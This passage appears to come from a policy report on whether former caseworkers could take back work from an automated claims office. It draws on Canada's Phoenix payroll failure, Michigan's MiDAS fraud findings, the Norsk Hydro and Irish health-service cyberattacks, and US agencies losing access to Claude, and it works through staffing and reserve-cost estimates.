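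The reports appeared before the deadline, so they count offers, not acceptances, and some workers may have been reluctant to return. When a judge ordered agencies to reinstate thousands of dismissed workers earlier that year, one of them, Sam Peterson, hesitated over the offer, according to Bellisle (2025), in *Forest Service employee who was fired, rehired and placed on leave*. Another, Sydney Smith, got her job back on paper but was immediately put on paid leave with no return date, so an agency could have counted her as rehired even though she was doing no work.

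Case reports of recalls tend to record the appeal, the offer or the people who came back, and seldom count those who declined. Even careful officials can choose misleading words. In mid-2020 the English health service reported that it had "deployed" 8,755 returners, but only 2,140 had jobs. In the nursing review, "deployed" meant that an employer had received someone's details. An agency that tests its reserve should count completed shifts and decided claims, and record each absentee's reason for not coming.

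Resentment is hard to measure from any of these cases. Britain's doctors and nurses had mostly left by choice and were returning to help in a national emergency, but many had unhappy memories of the job. In a GMC survey of more than 13,000 doctors who had stopped working in the UK, dissatisfaction and burnout were among the main reasons for leaving. Caseworkers who lost their jobs to software might welcome the work, or might be resentful enough to refuse it. The terms on which they left will matter, and an agency could improve those terms by including a retainer and a guaranteed rate of pay for returning in the redundancy agreement.

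### How long former caseworkers stay useful

In 2020, regulators had to decide how long health workers could have been away from practice and still return. British regulators first set the limit at three years, then raised it to five for nurses and six for doctors. American states varied more widely. *Just when I thought I was out, they pull me back in* describes rules ranging from a one-year limit to no limit, with some states requiring supervision. These limits show how much risk officials would accept in an emergency, but they don't measure how long people can be away before they become unsafe.

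A reserve list also seems to thin out quickly. The GMC registered 15,467 doctors who had left in the previous three years but only 6,800 who had left in the three years before that. More doctors may have left recently, and some of the earlier leavers may have moved abroad or returned to normal registration.

Whether former staff could cover a claims office's urgent work depends mostly on how many join the reserve. Suppose 1,000 caseworkers leave when the AI takes over. If a fifth of them volunteer, as with the nurses, and 60% of those report and work at half speed, they replace 60 posts, a fifth of the 300 posts of urgent work in the earlier example. If each year 10% of members drop out and the rest lose 10% of their productivity, as before, they replace about 32 posts after three years and 21 after five. Under these assumptions, a voluntary list of former staff would never be enough by itself.

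If former staff had a legal duty to return, with all 1,000 on the list and the 83% show rate of the recalled soldiers, they would cover 415 posts at first. They could do all the urgent work for about a year and a half, or for about three years if both yearly losses were 5% instead of 10%. These estimates are optimistic, because most of those soldiers had left within the previous year.

Former staff remain useful for longer as guides than as the main workforce. They remember how the office worked without the AI, including which records to request first, what a suspicious medical report looks like, and which shortcuts caused trouble on appeal. In the voluntary example, about 120 people would report in the first year and 71 after five years. By the earlier calculation, getting 600 people working within four weeks would take 50 competent supervisors, so 71 would still be enough, provided that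 someone had first taught them the current rules.

Former caseworkers could probably form the main workforce for one to three years after automation, but only if most of them have to return. They could supervise and train others for about five years. After that, an agency might still want a few who understand an old computer system or an unusual type of claim. A complete rewrite of the benefit's rules would shorten all these periods.

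To improve the odds, the agency could make the yearly meeting suggested earlier a paid day on which former caseworkers also decide a few recent claims without help. For 200 volunteers, this would cost less than one salary, and it would show how many still come and how many can still do the work. In the first year, the agency should also pay them to write down how they handled claims by hand, while they still remember.

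## Cases in which automated work had to return to people

No public record describes an office where AI had decided every case and people then had to take the work back. The nearest cases involve older software, cyberattacks and the sudden loss of an AI assistant. Canada's federal pay system is by far the best documented. The government cut most of its pay specialist jobs in 46 departments shortly before its new payroll software failed, and ten years later it still employed hundreds of temporary staff to deal with the results.

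### Canada's missing pay advisers

Canadian federal departments used to have their own pay advisers, who entered promotions, leave and overtime into a 40-year-old system and corrected mistakes. The government then made two changes at once. It moved the pay work of 46 departments to a single centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick, and it bought new software, called Phoenix, for all 101 departments. By early 2016 it had eliminated about 1,200 adviser posts in the 46 departments and replaced them with 460 advisers and 90 support staff, according to the Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017). The other 55 departments kept their 800 or so advisers. Phoenix was conventional software, not AI, but the government expected it to let 460 people do the work of 1,200 and to save 70 million Canadian dollars a year. (All the dollar amounts for Canada are Canadian.)

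The experienced staff began leaving years before the software arrived. According to testimony on openparliament.ca, the first advisers received notices in January 2012 and the last group in October 2014. Jean Goulet of the Auditor General's office explained in evidence for the Standing Senate Committee on National Finance's *The Pay Problem* (2018) that very few agreed to move to Miramichi. The centre therefore hired many people with little experience.

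Phoenix went live in two stages, in February and April 2016, and pay errors began immediately. By June 2017 the centre had 494,534 requests waiting from more than 150,000 employees, nearly 49,000 of whom had waited over a year. Across the whole government, departments estimated they owed $228 million to 51,000 underpaid employees and had overpaid another 59,000 by $295 million.

### Lost staff and faulty software

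The best evidence on the staff cuts comes from 2015, when the new advisers were still using the old system, so Phoenix can't have slowed them down. The Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) found that advisers in the departments had each handled an average of 184 employees' pay files. Officials expected this to rise to 200 in Miramichi and then to 400 with Phoenix. In July 2015, six months after the Miramichi centre had finished hiring, its advisers could manage only about 150 each. The Auditor General blamed this largely on a lack of training and experience, although incomplete files from the departments may have contributed.

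The fall in headcount mattered more than the fall in skill. The 46 departments had 184,000 employees. At the old rate, 460 advisers could have served 46% of them, and at the new rate they could serve 38%. Serving everyone at the new rate would have taken about 1,230 advisers, roughly as many as the government had removed. The plan therefore depended on Phoenix more than doubling the number of employees each adviser could serve.

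The figure of 150 files is mildly encouraging for a reserve, because it means a centre with many recruits worked at 82% of the old advisers' rate, compared with the 25% or 50% assumed for returning reservists in the earlier cost examples. But the recruits had at least six months to learn on a working system, and some of their colleagues were experienced.

The backlog was already growing before Phoenix. It rose from 41,774 requests in January 2015 to 95,589 a year later, about 4,500 a month, partly because departments were still transferring files. Over the next 17 months it grew by about 23,500 a month. Not all of that acceleration was due to the software, because the government also doubled the centre's workload at launch by sending it the remaining 92,000 employees' files.

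The Phoenix software had serious faults. To stay within budget, the executives in charge had removed or postponed more than 100 functions, including the processing of retroactive pay. Of 111 planned functions that the Auditor General checked, 30 were missing at launch. A fifth of the rest had failed their tests, and nobody had retested them. Entering some kinds of data while Phoenix was calculating pay caused errors, so the department locked advisers out of parts of the system for about half of working days, a problem that more advisers could not have solved.

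The departments that kept their advisers provide a rough comparison. Statistics Canada kept its own pay teams, and officials told the Senate committee that 20% of its 7,500 employees had had a pay problem. The prison service, Correctional Service Canada, laid off all its pay staff, and more than two-thirds of its employees received incorrect pay. However, prison officers work shifts, which Phoenix handled badly, so the prison service would probably have done worse than Statistics Canada even if it had kept its advisers. Keeping staff did not prevent errors. In a sample covering all departments, 51% of employees had an error in their pay on 19 April 2017.

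Phoenix would therefore have made many mistakes even with a full staff. The cuts left too few people to correct them, and many of those people were still learning the job. The effects of the software and the cuts can't be separated precisely from the figures, but what happened in 2015 shows that the centre would have been badly short of staff even if the government had kept the old software.

### Why Canada did not go back

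The staff cuts also made it harder to delay or abandon Phoenix. IBM, which had customised the software, proposed postponing the launch until July and August 2016. Regan Watts of IBM told the Senate committee that managers needed everything running by April because the advisers had already received their notices. Carla Qualtrough, the minister responsible for Phoenix in 2018, said of the old system, "We didn't have people to run the system."

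Both witnesses had reasons to present events this way, since IBM was defending its work and the minister was defending her government's decision. Goulet pointed out that the old system kept running until April 2016 for departments that had not yet moved. He thought a return might have been possible for a while, but his office had not checked. Even so, this is the best real example of the problem described earlier, where an organisation keeps using a bad system because it has no workable alternative.

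The contingency plan did little to help. The department finished it less than two weeks before launch and never tested it. All but one of its scenarios assumed that Phoenix would keep operating while staff fixed the problem, and it did not assign responsibilities. The consultancy Gartner had recommended running the old and new systems side by side, which would have required enough staff to run both. An agency that automates claims should keep its caseworkers until the AI has handled a full range of real cases, and delay the redundancy notices if the tests run late.

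### Seven months to assemble 220 people

The department took four months to recognise that it had a serious problem. In June 2016 the minister ordered it to hire 100 people for a temporary pay unit in Gatineau, across the river from Ottawa. The Government of Canada (2016) said it chose Gatineau because people with pay expertise lived there. According to evidence given to the House of Commons (2016) in September, the department had hired 57 advisers for Gatineau and three other offices by the end of July. By September it had about 220 people in the new units, who were still learning new skills with each case.

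Seven months after the launch, and 13 weeks after the minister's order, the government had assembled fewer than half as many people as the centre had started with, even though it had money, political urgency and a pool of recently displaced specialists. A claims agency that started from nothing should not expect to do much better.

| Date | Pay staff | Requests waiting |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015, old system | 550 | 41,774 |
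| January 2016, old system | 550 | 95,589 |
| April 2016, Phoenix in all departments | 550 | 206,223 |
| June 2017 | About 1,120 | 494,534 |
| April and May 2018 | 1,455 | 596,000 |

The last row uses the department's own count of requests, which may differ slightly from the Auditor General's count in the rows above. The June 2017 total includes 315 advisers hired for new pay offices, 90 more in Miramichi and 65 recruited to apply new union agreements. The department had also trained 72 people inside the departments it served and 32 others, mostly borrowed from elsewhere in government, who worked evening shifts. Departments expected to need at least 820 more people of their own. Including those 820, the additions came to nearly 1,400, more than the 1,200 posts the government had cut.

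The government also asked former staff with pay experience to come back for three or four months, and Federal Retirees, an association of retired public servants, passed on the request. The salary was between $54,374 and $58,586, and they had to work on site in Gatineau or Miramichi. The advertisement doesn't show how many accepted. The terms were poor for people who had already declined to move to Miramichi, and letting former advisers work from home would probably have attracted more of them.

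The union PSAC's *Q&A on Compensation Advisor Memorandum of Understanding* describes measures, in place until June 2018, to recruit and retain compensation advisers in both the pay centre and departments.

### What the new staff could do

Adding staff did not clear the backlog quickly. Between the launch and June 2017, there were only two months in which the centre processed more requests than it received. The hardest cases took longest. In July 2016 the department had promised to clear requests from 82,000 employees by the end of October. In December, 15,000 of those employees were still waiting, and Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Important message to Government of Canada employees regarding public service pay issues* (2016) explained that their cases needed expert advisers and slow manual calculations. Six months later, 5,000 were still waiting. A reserve made up mainly of novices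 would probably be left with a similar group of hard cases, so it should assign its few experts to them from the start.

By 2018 the government had cut general training for pay advisers to 12 months, from 18 a year earlier. Everyone the senators met in Miramichi wanted the 18-month training restored. Training on Phoenix took four days. Some employees who had learned only simple transactions then had to handle complex ones. Of about 1,115 people processing pay in April 2018, more than 400 had joined that winter or spring. Overworked supervisors sometimes left staff to work without help for weeks.

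The centre did better once it reorganised the work. It had assigned people to types of transaction, but in a pilot it formed "pods", teams that each served particular departments and learned their pay rules. The department's deputy minister told a committee that the pods had cut the backlog in three departments by 30%, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. The pilot had 25 advisers for 10,000 employees, or one for every 400, which was the productivity officials had originally promised. The pilot departments still had a backlog, and their pay may have been simpler than most. But the result suggests giving returning caseworkers a group of claims to learn thoroughly, much as British hospitals made more use of returners who already knew the hospital.

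The number of requests waiting peaked at about 633,000 in January 2018, nearly two years after the launch, and then began to fall. The Senate committee calculated that clearing them at that spring's rate would take a little over five years.

### Ten years later

The Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026) found that the backlog of pay transactions was 410,270 in April 2023, peaked at 447,080, and was still 233,653 in September 2025. The remaining transactions affected more than 133,000 employees. Two-thirds were over a year old, and 7%, or about 16,000, were over six years old. The count excludes new requests still within the processing time limit, so it is not directly comparable with the 2018 figures.

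The same audit shows how an agency can misjudge its own recovery. The department timed only its advisers' work on each transaction, leaving out the time they spent checking it and waiting for documents from other departments. Its public dashboard showed 186,000 transactions outside the time limit in late September 2025, about a fifth fewer than the Auditor General counted a few days later. After a handback, an agency should measure the claimant's whole wait, from application to correct payment.

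People still do most of the work. In the month to 25 March 2026, the centre processed 79,000 transactions by hand and 25,000 automatically, according to Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026). The number waiting had fallen to 206,000, but 92,000 of those were more than a year old. The department had aimed to have none that old by then. It now hopes that AI will speed up the work.

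Many of the workers are still temporary. In 2026 the department extended the contracts of 750 to 800 term employees until the end of December, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Feds extend 800 term contracts to brace for wave of public service*. The government also set aside $36 million for extra capacity at the centre. It expected to cut about 30,000 public service jobs, and each departure creates work on final pay and severance. Job cuts elsewhere in government can therefore increase demand for a reserve while leaving fewer colleagues to help.

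### The bill for Phoenix

The Senate committee put unplanned spending on Phoenix at about $2.2 billion over the seven years to 2022–23, compared with hoped-for savings of $70 million a year. Extra staff and other processing capacity made up the largest part, at $258 million a year. In 2024–25 the government spent $937.5 million on the system, according to the Government of Canada's *Phoenix pay system expenditures, 2024–25 ($ millions)*. That included $316.2 million for extra capacity, four and a half times the planned yearly saving. A preliminary estimate puts the cost of the replacement, Dayforce, at more than $4.2 billion.

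A reserve would have cost far less. Paying all 1,200 former advisers for ten training days a year would have cost about 55 salaries, or roughly $3 million at the rates offered to retirees. If the reserve had prevented just 1% of the $2.2 billion, the saving would have covered about seven years of training pay. But a reserve might not have worked, because former advisers knew the pay rules but not Phoenix, and they could not have repaired its missing functions. They would have been most useful if the government had kept the old system running, because they could then have returned to work they already knew.

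Like Canada, Queensland Health, an Australian state department with 78,000 employees, recovered slowly from a faulty payroll system, which it introduced in 2010. It had a comprehensive recovery plan within four months, whereas Canada still lacked a government-wide structure for managing its problem after 16 months. Faster planning probably helped, but Queensland needed over 1,000 staff and contractors and more than $1.2 billion, and was still dealing with problems eight years later.

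### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system that compared claimants' records with their employers' and could find someone guilty of fraud without human review. The agency also reduced its staff by about a third, roughly 400 people. The state demanded repayment and heavy penalties from claimants who were wrongly accused, and could take the money from their wages or tax refunds.

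The agency stopped making fraud findings by computer alone in 2015, and its remaining staff had to review the old ones. They examined 40,195 findings that the computer had made by itself and found that 85% were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589 findings, and 44% of those were wrong. The review lasted until 2017, and the state repaid about 21 million US dollars.

The second error rate is lower but still far too high for human involvement to count as a safeguard. The two groups of cases may have differed, so the gap between the rates doesn't measure how much the staff helped. The case also shows how much work a loss of trust can create. If each of the 62,784 files took two hours to review, one person would need about 71 years to review them all, and staff would still have new claims to handle.

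Michigan's agency still handled unemployment claims, so its staff had not lost the whole function, and MiDAS was a set of automated rules, not a modern AI model. The case is therefore better evidence about the size of a review than about whether former caseworkers could restart an office.

### Workers who still knew the paper process

In March 2019 a cyberattack hit Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with about 35,000 employees. Many of its plants switched to manual operation and worked from paper orders, and some retired employees who remembered the older methods came back to help. The division that makes shaped aluminium products ran at about half its normal output in the first days and recovered much of the rest within about a week. The attack cost the company around 600 million kroner (roughly 70 million US dollars) in the first half of the year.

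Ireland's health service had a similar experience in May 2021, when it shut down its computer systems after a ransomware attack. Doctors and nurses went back to pen and paper the same day. Patients still received care, but hospitals cancelled many appointments, and staff could not look up records or send test results in the usual way. The attackers handed over a decryption key within a week, but a review by the consultancy PwC found that the health service took until September to restore nearly all its applications.

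These organisations responded in hours, whereas Canada took months, mainly because the people they needed were already at work. No one had to find them, check them or persuade them to move. These staff also did the underlying job every day. A nurse whose computer fails still knows how to treat a patient, but staff who have only supervised an AI may be out of practice.

The Irish case also shows that skilled people need access to their information. If only the AI system can search a claimant's stored evidence, the agency could lose the use of its case files, as well as its automated decisions, when the system fails. It should keep readable copies somewhere that does not depend on the AI. Norsk Hydro's workers could use paper orders because they knew what an order had to contain, and a returning caseworker would need to know at least that much about each claim.

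### Agencies that lost Claude

A government agency can lose an AI tool quickly. In March 2026, after a presidential order to stop using Anthropic's products, the US Department of Health and Human Services cut off its staff's access to Claude within hours. Other agencies had six months to stop using it.

Staff lost an assistant but could do the work themselves or switch to a rival company's model. They were still in their jobs and still responsible for the results. Anyone who had built prompts or software around Claude would have had more to replace than someone who used it to tidy up a letter. The episode therefore shows how abruptly access can end, but it provides little evidence about whether people could take over a function they no longer performed.

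If an automated claims office needed 13 weeks to assemble its people, as Canada did, six months' notice would be enough to call them, arrange their access and retrain them before the system stopped. With only a few hours' notice, urgent claims that take 300 full-time staff to handle would build up a backlog of about 19,500 person-days of work before the first reservists started. A contract with the supplier can guarantee a notice period, but a government order can override it, so the agency should plan for a few hours' notice.

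### What a few failures can establish

Auditors and legislators studied Phoenix and MiDAS because they failed. If another government automated a payroll, found a fault and moved the work back to experienced staff, it would probably attract no inquiry. These cases therefore cannot show how often automated work has to return to people, or how long the return takes on average. They also cannot show what share of reservists would turn up when called, because none of the organisations had a list of reservists who had agreed to come.

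A single case can disprove a general assumption. Canada's experience shows that a government cannot always rehire its specialists quickly, even when it is willing to pay. Michigan's shows that a function may need people long after the automated decisions stop, because someone has to check the old ones.

The contrast between the slow and fast recoveries is suggestive but not conclusive, because the organisations faced different problems. Those that coped best in the first days had kept people who did the work, but they could also return to methods that had worked the week before once they had removed the attackers and restored their systems. Canada had to repair a system that had never worked properly while paying people every two weeks. Keeping its advisers would have given it more people to correct the errors and a better chance of returning to the old system, but it would still have needed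 to fix or replace Phoenix.
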